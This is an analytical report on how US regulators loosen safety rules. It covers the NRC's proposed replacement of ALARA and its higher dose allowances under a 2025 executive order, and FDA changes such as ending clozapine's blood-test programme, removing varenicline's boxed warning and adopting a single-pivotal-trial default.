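In September 2003 the NRC dropped its requirement for hydrogen recombiners and relaxed its rules on hydrogen monitoring. It kept the measures that work in a severe accident, such as filling some containment buildings with nitrogen and fitting igniters in others to burn the hydrogen off early. Plant owners wanted the change because recombiners were expensive to maintain, but the loosening was based on evidence that existed before the decision and came largely from government-sponsored research. The change came about 24 years after the Three Mile Island accident and well over a decade after much of the research.

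The recombiner decision was part of a wider shift towards what the NRC calls risk-informed rules. Earlier rules required plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each event occurs and each safeguard fails, and multiply the probabilities along every path to a damaged core. Guidance from 1998 lets a plant request a change that slightly raises the estimated frequency of core damage, normally by no more than one in 100,000 per year. If a hundred reactors each used that full allowance once, the country could expect one additional core-damage accident every 1,000 years.

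In 2004 the NRC went further and allowed operators to use ordinary industrial standards for safety equipment that contributes little to the overall risk. Adoption was slow, and the agency did not approve the first plant to use the rule, Vogtle in Georgia, until 2014. The evidence for these changes was less direct than for the recombiners because it came mostly from model estimates, which can omit causes of failure that nobody thought to include.

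### The order of May 2025

The loosening now under way began differently, with a presidential order. On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, proposals were due within nine months and final rules within eighteen, by 23 November 2026. "EO 14300 was the catalyst," the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release (2026) on the order's first anniversary. The release also credited the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law that Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024.

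The largest reactor proposal, which came on 1 July 2026, is 553 pages long and covers licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). It also covers safety oversight and the choice of sites (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

Smaller changes have moved faster. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies applying for a commercial licence use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet every existing requirement and explain how their design differs from the test reactor, so the rule mainly saves repeated work.

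In November the agency announced a narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The panel's chairman supported the change. The NRC's March timetable had given the planned rule a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The stated purpose was to meet the order's licensing deadlines while keeping independent review, so the reason given was speed rather than new evidence about safety.

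Objections have stopped at least one change for now. The NRC tried to put an expiry date on its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. It used a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone raises a significant objection. After people objected, the commission withdrew the expiry date and left the matter for a separate rule, according to JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*.

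### The linear model and ALARA

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation dose. High doses clearly cause cancer, but the effect of low doses is very hard to measure. Regulators therefore assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe, which is called the linear no-threshold model (LNT). The NRC uses a figure of 0.0005 added fatal cancers per rem, a unit of dose that adjusts for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.

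A person living next to a nuclear site who received 10 millirem a year for 70 years would receive 0.7 rem in total. At a risk of 0.0005 per rem, the added risk of fatal cancer is 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900. Roughly 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so the dose would raise that person's risk from 20% to 20.035%. To detect a difference that small, a study with conventional statistical standards would need to follow some 20 million people in each of two groups for life. Differences between the groups in smoking, diet and other factors could still obscure it.

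If every dose of radiation carries some risk, doses below the legal limit can still cause harm. The rules therefore also require keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limit. The annual limit is 5 rem for a worker and 100 millirem for a member of the public, but a plant that could cheaply halve a permitted dose is supposed to do so. ALARA entered the American rules in 1971, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). It applies to hospitals and laboratories as well as power plants.

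When the commission last overhauled the rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted LNT as a policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. ALARA was therefore a precaution, and at the lowest doses it may be a false positive, a rule against a risk that does not exist.

Nuclear News reports that two large continuing studies of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have found a linear association between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. The NRC cites a 2020 review which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers. Biologists have found that cells repair damaged DNA and adapt to low doses, which makes a straight-line model too simple, but these findings have not produced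 an alternative that regulators can use.

### A rule that moved in neither direction

The NRC has twice decided against lowering its dose limit for workers, although a ratchet should have tightened the limits whenever experts became more worried. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations many countries follow, advised cutting the average worker limit from 5 rem a year to 2, but the NRC declined. NRC staff began work on an update in 2002 and recommended a basis for lowering the worker limit in 2012, but the commissioners rejected the recommendation.

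The staff asked for public comment on a more modest update in 2014. They received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most of the comments opposed the revision, largely because commenters doubted that its benefits were worth the cost. The agency abandoned the work in December 2016. The worker limit is still 5 rem a year. The limit for the lens of the eye is still 15 rem a year, although the congressionally chartered National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommended lowering it to 5 in 2016 after new evidence on cataracts.

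Attempts to loosen the rules also failed. In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop relying on LNT, raise the worker limit to 10 rem, raise the public limit to the same level and abolish ALARA. The petitioners based their case on hormesis, the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people. The commission rejected the petitions in August 2021, six and a half years later. It found no compelling evidence for applying hormesis to safety rules, and it answered complaints about cost by saying that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

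This record fits friction, which makes rules hard to change in either direction, better than a ratchet, which makes them hard only to loosen. Over the same period, the agency considered scientific advice to tighten the limits and petitions to loosen them. Each process took years, and the agency kept the existing limits.

### What the July 2026 proposal would change

Executive Order 14300 called LNT "flawed" and told the NRC to reconsider both it and ALARA. It also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, below which no further precaution would be necessary. Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, recommended abolishing ALARA and raising the dose limits in a July 2025 report. *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard* (Camacho, 2026) cites three people who said that, by March 2026, a draft inside the NRC would have loosened some of those limits.

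The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July, was more cautious. The commission kept the linear model as the most appropriate one available, and refused to adopt determinate limits for cancer because no scientific consensus supports a threshold. It also left the general dose limits for workers and the public in place. But it proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which specified precautions begin at specified doses. For example, workers would need training above an expected 100 millirem a year and individual monitoring above 500, as existing rules require.

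Several provisions would nevertheless let some people receive more radiation than they may now:

| Who receives the dose | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 rem a year, or up to 10 under a special procedure with a lifetime cap | Up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stays within 25 |
| Neighbours, from routine emissions | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem, or a higher figure below 100 if the operator can justify it by cost |
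| The public, with special permission | Up to 500 millirem a year | No fixed maximum |
| Caregivers of hospital patients treated with radioactive material | 500 millirem, or more by exemption | 2 rem, or more by exemption |
| Caregivers after the patient goes home | 500 millirem | 5 rem per course of treatment |
| People near a reactor, as calculated for certain accidents | 2.5 or 6.3 rem, depending on the accident | 10 rem |

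The change for workers would let them use allowance left over from earlier years. Someone who received 4.5 rem in each of the previous four years has used 18 of the 25 rem permitted over five years, and could receive 7 in the fifth. Someone who received 2 rem in each of those years could receive 10, the most the rule would allow in a single year. Under the linear model, this person's added risk from the fifth year would be 10 × 0.0005, or 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 400 at the ordinary limit. Women who have declared a pregnancy and workers under 18 could not take part.

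Employers can already exceed the annual limit through "planned special exposures", but none has reported using them since they became available in 1991. The NRC thinks the paperwork deters employers, partly because they must reconstruct a worker's lifetime dose. Its new procedure would require records for only five years. It would allow the same maximum dose in one year, but employers would be much more likely to use it.

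By the earlier calculation, an emissions limit of 25 millirem a year would allow a dose of 1.75 rem over 70 years, which adds a risk of death of about 1 in 1,100. Compared with the present limit of 10 millirem, that is one more death for every 1,900 people who receive the full dose all their lives. Few people would receive that much. The studies that the Environmental Protection Agency used in 1989 covered 412 facilities, none of which gave its neighbours more than 10 millirem a year, and most gave them no more than 1. These low doses make the proposal less dangerous, but they also suggest that the present limit was not much of an obstacle to existing facilities.

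### When is a dose low enough?

The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA gives no clear point at which to stop reducing doses. It argues that the word "reasonably" no longer limits what companies do, because they fear enforcement and so adopt almost any available means of reducing a dose. Companies also differ widely in how much they will spend on this. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), industry representatives similarly complain that "reasonable" is subjective and that inspectors have demanded measures that safety does not justify.

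One test the agency accepts compares a measure's cost with the radiation dose it avoids, valuing each person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. Suppose extra shielding costs $100,000. If it would save a crew 30 person-rem, each person-rem avoided costs about $3,300, and the company should install it. If it would save only 10, each costs $10,000, and the company could leave the shielding out as long as everyone stayed within the dose limits.

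The price is the value society places on preventing a death multiplied by the risk of a fatal cancer per rem, so the test depends on the linear model. If there were a safe threshold, avoiding a dose below it would be worth nothing, and if the linear model underestimated the risk, the price would be too low. The NRC has kept the assumption its critics wanted it to abandon and used it to decide when a precaution costs too much. This is a sensible way to make "reasonable" precise, and it resembles what the ICRP meant by the term.

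The agency considered clarifying ALARA instead of abolishing it, but rejected that option, saying the confusion would persist. In 2021 it had described ALARA as a duty to take reasonable measures, and it now says that this description "remains true today". It says it changed course because of experience with how companies apply the rule. It reports that the industry's own spending thresholds significantly exceed the official price, which is relevant evidence. But people had already complained of excessive costs in their comments on the 2015 petitions, so the problem was not new.

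The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000. Spread over the country's about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, the industry's savings come to some $95,000 a year per gigawatt, roughly the output of one large reactor. Some benefits are hard to measure, especially for companies designing new reactors. Even so, the agency's own figures give little support to the idea that ALARA is a major reason nuclear power is expensive.

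### Objections and replies

Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses. Bahadori thinks the proposal is broadly consistent with current science and agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA, but notes that the NRC does not acknowledge key studies supporting the linear model. Bahadori also sees a practical drawback to raising the emissions figure, because the current one is so low that it makes it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours.

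Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports the graded approach but objects to parts of it. Martinez would give workers individual dosimeters starting at 100 millirem a year rather than 500. Martinez also argues that extending the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure is inconsistent with what scientists know about radiation and cancer. Employers might also reward workers for accepting higher doses, in which case the workers' consent would not be fully free.

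The Union of Concerned Scientists objected when Trump signed the order. Its physicist Edwin Lyman warned that the order would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely. The commission later showed some independence by keeping LNT, which the president had called flawed, and by not adopting the higher general limits that the Idaho laboratory wanted. But it also cited a declared energy emergency and international competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence as reasons to act urgently, and neither affects how much cancer a given dose of radiation causes.

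Supporters reply that the limits provide the essential protection. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Nieh as saying, "We're just removing the ambiguity." Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and faster progress for companies designing small ones. The NRC adds that existing radiation programmes would still comply and that nobody would have to relax them.

The NRC (2026) also said, in the press release announcing the proposal, that its limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". That claim is defensible for the public limit of 100 millirem a year, but much harder to defend for workers. Martinez points to studies that found risk below a cumulative 10 rem, which a worker at the legal limit would reach in two years. Workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, which the NRC attributes to precautions generally based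 on ALARA. If companies relaxed those precautions, doses could rise a lot without exceeding the limit. People living near nuclear sites could also receive higher doses than they do now (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

### Still a proposal

In March 2026, the NRC said it was on target to meet the order's deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). It accepted comments on the radiation rule until 31 August, and the rule was still a proposal late that month (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). The agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December, so ALARA seems to remain in force for its licensees, 55 years after it entered the rules.

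The Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own sites, removed ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change was partly meant to reduce "economic and operational burdens". It came less than eight months after the president's order, whereas the NRC took more than six years to answer the 2015 petitions.

Given the timing, politics is the most likely cause of both changes. Research published since 2021 had not weakened the case for the linear model, and the NRC had refused a similar request in 2021. The order made the agency willing to reopen the question. Evidence had more influence on the details. The commission said it kept the linear model and rejected determinate limits because no threshold has been proven. The evidence for a clearer stopping point is moderately good, because it rests on how companies actually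 spend money. The case for raising the emissions figure is weaker, because it rests partly on evidence that cells adapt to low doses, and Nuclear News observed that the agency cites no source for this.

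## Medicines: restrictions on single drugs and the proof needed for approval

Low doses of radiation cause too few cancers to count, so nuclear regulators seldom learn whether a precaution was necessary. Drug regulators have better data, because thousands or millions of people take the same product and randomised trials can compare people who take it with similar people who do not. The FDA restricts particular drugs that carry unusual risks, and it requires every new drug to meet a general standard of proof before sale. It has lifted several of the restrictions after new data appeared. The general standard, which Congress tightened in 1962, has changed much more slowly, and mostly through exceptions.

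### Clozapine's compulsory blood tests

Doctors generally consider clozapine the most effective drug for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died of resulting infections in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in several countries.

Clozapine came back because some patients had no good alternative. In 1988 Kane and colleagues published a trial of 268 patients whom other drugs had failed. Within six weeks, 30% of those on clozapine improved, compared with 4% of those on chlorpromazine, an older drug. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that every patient had a weekly blood test. Pharmacies could not dispense the next week's tablets without the result, a system that doctors called "no blood, no drug". The manufacturer, Sandoz, at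 first sold the tablets and tests only as a package, for about $9,000 a year. It stopped doing so after state governments sued.

The results went to a national registry, so the restriction produced the evidence for relaxing it. In 1993 Alvir and colleagues reported on the first 11,555 patients. Of these, 73 had developed the most severe form of the blood disorder, 61 of them within the first three months, and two had died from it. In 1998 Honigfeld and colleagues reported on almost 100,000 patients, of whom 382 had developed the disorder and 12 had died from it. Based on rates from before the drug's launch, 149 deaths would have been expected. The comparison came from the company's own registry, but the findings suggested that testing saved lives and that most patients ran little risk after the early months. The FDA relaxed the testing schedule in steps.

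| From | Blood tests |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Weekly for as long as treatment lasted |
| 1998 | Weekly for six months, then every two weeks |
| 2005 | Weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, then every four weeks |
| 2015 | Same schedule, but doctors could continue treatment at lower cell counts |
| 2025 | Same schedule, as a recommendation and no longer a condition of supply |

The 2015 change tightened some duties as well. The FDA merged the manufacturers' separate registries into a single "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" (REMS), a programme of special safeguards in which doctors and pharmacies had to enrol. But it lowered the threshold for interrupting treatment from 1,500 to 1,000 neutrophils, the white blood cells being monitored, per microlitre of blood. It set a still lower threshold for people whose counts are naturally low, a harmless trait common among people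 of African descent. The old limits had kept many people with this trait off the drug.

The FDA relaxed enforcement before it changed the rule. In November 2021 the programme moved to a new computer system, and many doctors and pharmacists could not get through to enrol. Within days the FDA announced that pharmacists could dispense clozapine without the programme's authorisation.

The agency then re-examined the whole programme, asking whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they actually tested their patients. According to the FDA (2025), the studies covered 20 years of data from several health systems, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. They confirmed that the risk is greatest in the first months and never reaches zero, and indicated that prescribers know far more about it than they did in 1989. In November 2024 the agency's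 outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that compulsory reporting was no longer necessary. According to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), on 24 February 2025 the agency stopped expecting anyone to take part. It formally ended the programme on 13 June.

Evidence drove this loosening. Politics is an unlikely cause, since the advisers voted under Biden and the agency acted under Trump. The danger was real, so the change did not correct a false positive. The evidence undermined only the need to withhold tablets until a form arrived. The first relaxation came about five years after Alvir's paper, and the programme ended 32 years after it.

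That delay harmed some patients. A late laboratory result could interrupt treatment, and a patient who misses two days of clozapine has to start again at a very low dose. Patients and carers told the advisers that the programme sometimes blocked access. Losing access could be serious because clozapine lowers the risk of suicide. Tiihonen and colleagues (2009) followed 66,881 Finnish patients and found a death rate 26% lower on clozapine than on perphenazine, another antipsychotic. Doctors may have chosen healthier or more reliable patients for clozapine, which would exaggerate the difference. American doctors prescribe clozapine to only a small fraction of the people who might benefit, but its other side effects also deter them, and nobody has measured how much of the shortfall the programme caused.

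### Varenicline and the trial the FDA ordered

Clozapine's registry collected data as a by-product, whereas the FDA ordered an experiment on varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking. The agency had approved the drug in 2006, and Pfizer sold it as Chantix. Some users were soon reported to have become aggressive or suicidal, and in July 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

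The reports could not show that varenicline was the cause. Giving up nicotine can cause low mood and irritability, and smokers already have higher rates of mental illness than other people. Only a comparison with people who were quitting without the drug could separate these causes. Congress had given the FDA power in 2007 to require safety trials of drugs already on sale, and the agency used it to require trials from Pfizer and the maker of bupropion, another quitting aid with the same warning.

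The resulting trial, EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of them with a history of psychiatric illness. Researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for 12 more. Everyone took dummy versions of the treatments they were not receiving, so neither participants nor staff knew who had which. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in April 2016.

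| Treatment | Moderate or severe psychiatric events, no psychiatric history | The same, with a psychiatric history | Not smoking from week 9 to week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| Bupropion | 2.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 4.9% | 9.4% |

Among smokers without a psychiatric history, those on varenicline had fewer psychiatric events than those on placebo. Among smokers with such a history, those on varenicline had 1.6 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 0.4 points fewer to 3.6 points more). The trial therefore ruled out a large effect in people with mental illness, but not a modest one. It was also too small to exclude very rare harms. None of the roughly 2,000 people on varenicline killed themselves, but even if the true risk were one in 700, there would be about a 6% chance of no suicides in a group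 that size.

The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, eight months after the EAGLES trial was published and nearly seven and a half years after imposing the warning. The trial took up most of that time. Pfizer had asked the FDA to remove the warning in 2014, citing pooled trials and studies of medical records, but most of the agency's advisers preferred to wait for EAGLES. Pfizer, which had an interest in the result, helped pay for EAGLES, but the random assignment and concealment of treatments make that less worrying.

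More smokers probably died because of the delay, though the number depends on how many the warning deterred. Suppose the warning led 100,000 people to use patches instead of varenicline. At the trial's success rates, about 6,000 fewer of them would have been off cigarettes after six months. Many of those 6,000 would have relapsed later even if they had taken varenicline, but smoking kills about half of those who never stop.

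### Rosiglitazone: three years of restriction and a disputed verdict

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. The estimate was uncertain because it was based on only 158 heart attacks among nearly 28,000 patients. The company's own trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 people and found no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart disease and strokes. But its patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and an FDA reviewer who went through the case files found signs that this had biased how events were counted.

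In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients for whom other treatments had failed, and European regulators suspended sales altogether. The FDA also told the company to have independent scientists reassess the cardiovascular events in the RECORD trial. A team at Duke University reviewed the original records and reached almost the same result as the company. The team estimated the rate of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death on rosiglitazone at 0.95 times the rate on other drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.17. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in November 2013 and removed the remaining requirements in 2015.

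The restriction prompted the recount, but it also kept researchers from getting better evidence. The TIDE trial was to compare rosiglitazone with its closest rival, pioglitazone, in about 16,000 people. The FDA halted it in 2010 because it doubted that giving patients rosiglitazone was still ethical, so the agency had to judge the drug by re-reading an old and imperfect trial. In 2020 Wallach and colleagues analysed patient-level data from 33 trials and found a 33% increase in a combined measure of heart trouble and death, driven mainly by heart failure, but their evidence on heart attacks was inconclusive. Rosiglitazone therefore fits Hansen and Tickner's label for unresolved cases, "the jury is still out", better than "false positive".

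Patients lost less here than with clozapine, since pioglitazone was a close substitute. The alarm may even have helped patients, because in 2008 it led the FDA to ask makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out serious heart risks, which took large trials. One of those trials showed in 2015 that empagliflozin, a newer drug, cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38%. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the 2008 demand with a broader and less specific one.

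*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) counts the FDA's monitoring of drugs after approval among five American programmes that both revise rules and gather the evidence for doing so. The monitoring could work in these cases because the drugs stayed on sale. The demand for proof before approval is much harder to check, because there are no such monitoring data for the drugs it blocks.

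### What Congress demanded in 1962

Before 1962, American law required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Then doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative on sale in Europe, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by asking for more safety data. Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Proof of effectiveness was the main new demand, even though the disaster had been a failure of safety and the existing law had been enough to stop the drug in America.

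In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the amendments had harmed consumers. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to them. To see whether the amendments had kept out useless products, he looked at how sales of new drugs changed in the years after launch. If many of the drugs introduced before the amendments had been worthless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

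Both halves of the estimate can be disputed. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, before the law passed. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no comparable law until later. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. American regulation could therefore account for roughly a halving, and some of the rest must have had causes common to both countries. Counting new drugs also gives a trivial variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

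Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is weaker still, because it depends on doctors being able to tell from their own patients whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and others feel better on a placebo. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them, about 31%, ineffective. Some of these may have worked but lacked good studies, and many were combinations of existing ingredients rather than new drugs. Even so, many unproven products had stayed on the market for decades. The amendments probably did slow innovation, but Peltzman's estimate of the net loss includes almost none of the benefit of removing these products.

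### Earlier approval for serious diseases

Congress has never repealed the requirement that drugs be proven effective, but exceptions have eased it. Patients with deadly diseases won the first large exception. AIDS activists, who surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, argued that people with months to live could not wait for years of trials. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for serious illnesses. It lets a company show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict real benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial after the drug is on sale, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

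Surrogate measures sometimes predict survival very well. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths as doctors adopted it.

Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, shows how the exception can fail. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women, published in 2003. In that trial, 36% of the women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. Early birth served as a surrogate for harm to the baby. The placebo rate was unusually high even for women who had already had a premature baby, so there was reason to doubt that the result would hold elsewhere.

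The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, and its results came out in 2019. In the hormone group, 11.0% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and the babies in the hormone group were no healthier. Defenders of the drug pointed out that most of these women lived outside the United States and were at lower risk than those in the first trial. The FDA proposed to withdraw approval in 2020, the company contested it, and the agency ended sales in April 2023. The drug, which apparently did not work, had been on the market for 12 years, including about four after the evidence against it appeared. The mistaken approval took longer to undo than the restrictions on rosiglitazone or the warning on varenicline.

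Congress tightened the exception in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### How many false approvals to accept

Accelerated approval rests on the idea that a dying patient should tolerate more uncertainty than someone with a mild complaint. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how much more in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes its trial and *β* the chance that a good drug fails. If *p* is the probability, before the trial, that the drug works, the expected harm is

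(1 − *p*) × *α* × *A* + *p* × *β* × *R*

where *A* is the harm from approving a useless drug, such as its side effects, and *R* is the harm from rejecting a good one, which leaves the disease untreated. For a trial of a given size, a regulator can reduce *β* only by accepting a higher *α*. The conventional choice sets *α* at 2.5% for every disease.

Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and a trial would detect a good drug 80% of the time at the usual 2.5% threshold. If approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, a threshold of about 8% minimizes expected harm, and the trial then misses about 8% of good drugs. If rejecting a good drug is five times as harmful as approving a useless one, the best threshold rises to about 20%. The usual 2.5% is close to the best choice only if approving a useless drug is about five times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

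Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat took the burden of each disease from American health statistics and also let the size of the trial vary. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no effective treatment, they estimated that the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, they estimated that it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By these estimates, the FDA's uniform threshold is too strict for some diseases and slightly too lax for others.

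The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. At a threshold of 25%, one in four useless drugs would pass its trial, and the formula leaves out some of the harm this would do. Patients and insurers would pay for drugs that do nothing, some patients would miss better treatments, and companies would have less reason to look for drugs that work. Any such analysis also depends on a guess about how often candidate drugs work. Still, the argument is right that the debate over whether the FDA is too cautious has a flaw, because the answer can differ from one disease to another.

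### From two trials to one

The 1962 law used the plural "investigations", which people generally took to mean at least two trials. Congress relaxed the requirement in 1997. Since then the FDA has been able to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", according to its notice on *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). This evidence can include, for example, laboratory work on how the drug acts or trials of similar drugs.

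Practice then changed considerably without any further change in the law. Downing and colleagues found that a single main trial supported 37% of the uses for which the FDA approved new drugs between 2005 and 2012. In 2020, the same was true of more than half of that year's 49 new medicines, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of supporting studies was one.

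In 2025 the agency's leaders outlined a separate route for treatments so individual that randomised trials may be impossible. In February 2026 the commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, went much further. They announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, previously the exception, would be the default for new products. They kept the right to demand a second trial when, for instance, a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial has a flaw.

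Prasad and Makary concede that two trials are a powerful safeguard against luck. A useless substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that this safeguard matters less now, because companies no longer choose substances by guesswork and can check whether a drug hits its biological target. They add that a main trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that two badly designed trials prove less than one well-designed trial.

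Much depends on how many of the drugs entering late trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter late trials, and the trials pass 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Good drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
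| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

In the promising field, the second trial stops about 12 useless drugs but also 45 good ones. In the unpromising field, it stops about 22 useless drugs and only nine good ones. An industry analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 found that about 58% of drugs in late trials went on to an application for approval, which suggests that the average field is closer to the promising one. Some fields, such as Alzheimer's disease, have had far more failures. The table also assumes that trials give wrong results only by chance. A second trial can also reveal that the first enrolled an unusual group of patients, as happened with Makena.

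The FDA's draft guidance followed in June 2026 and is more careful than the article. Under the draft, a single trial should normally either be "highly persuasive" or have strong support from related trials. The FDA also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax for a single trial when the drug was unlikely to work to begin with. It may accept a weaker result where flexibility is justified, considering factors such as the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments. This is close to the reasoning of Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, although the agency sets no thresholds for particular diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft could leave the FDA to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies once had to justify omitting it.

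The change will matter most for common diseases, as the medical publication AJMC points out, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already. Many common diseases are not deadly and already have treatments, so the optimal-error analysis favors stricter thresholds for them. But two trials at 2.5% each amount to a threshold of about 0.06%, far below even the 1.2% to 1.5% calculated for prostate cancer. The analysis therefore gives some support to a single trial with a somewhat stricter threshold than usual, but none to a single trial with a looser threshold for a mild disease.

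Others objected to the new default itself. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the default. Kaplan fears that fewer studies mean weaker evidence of safety as well as of benefit. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are "exceptionally compelling", but in September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

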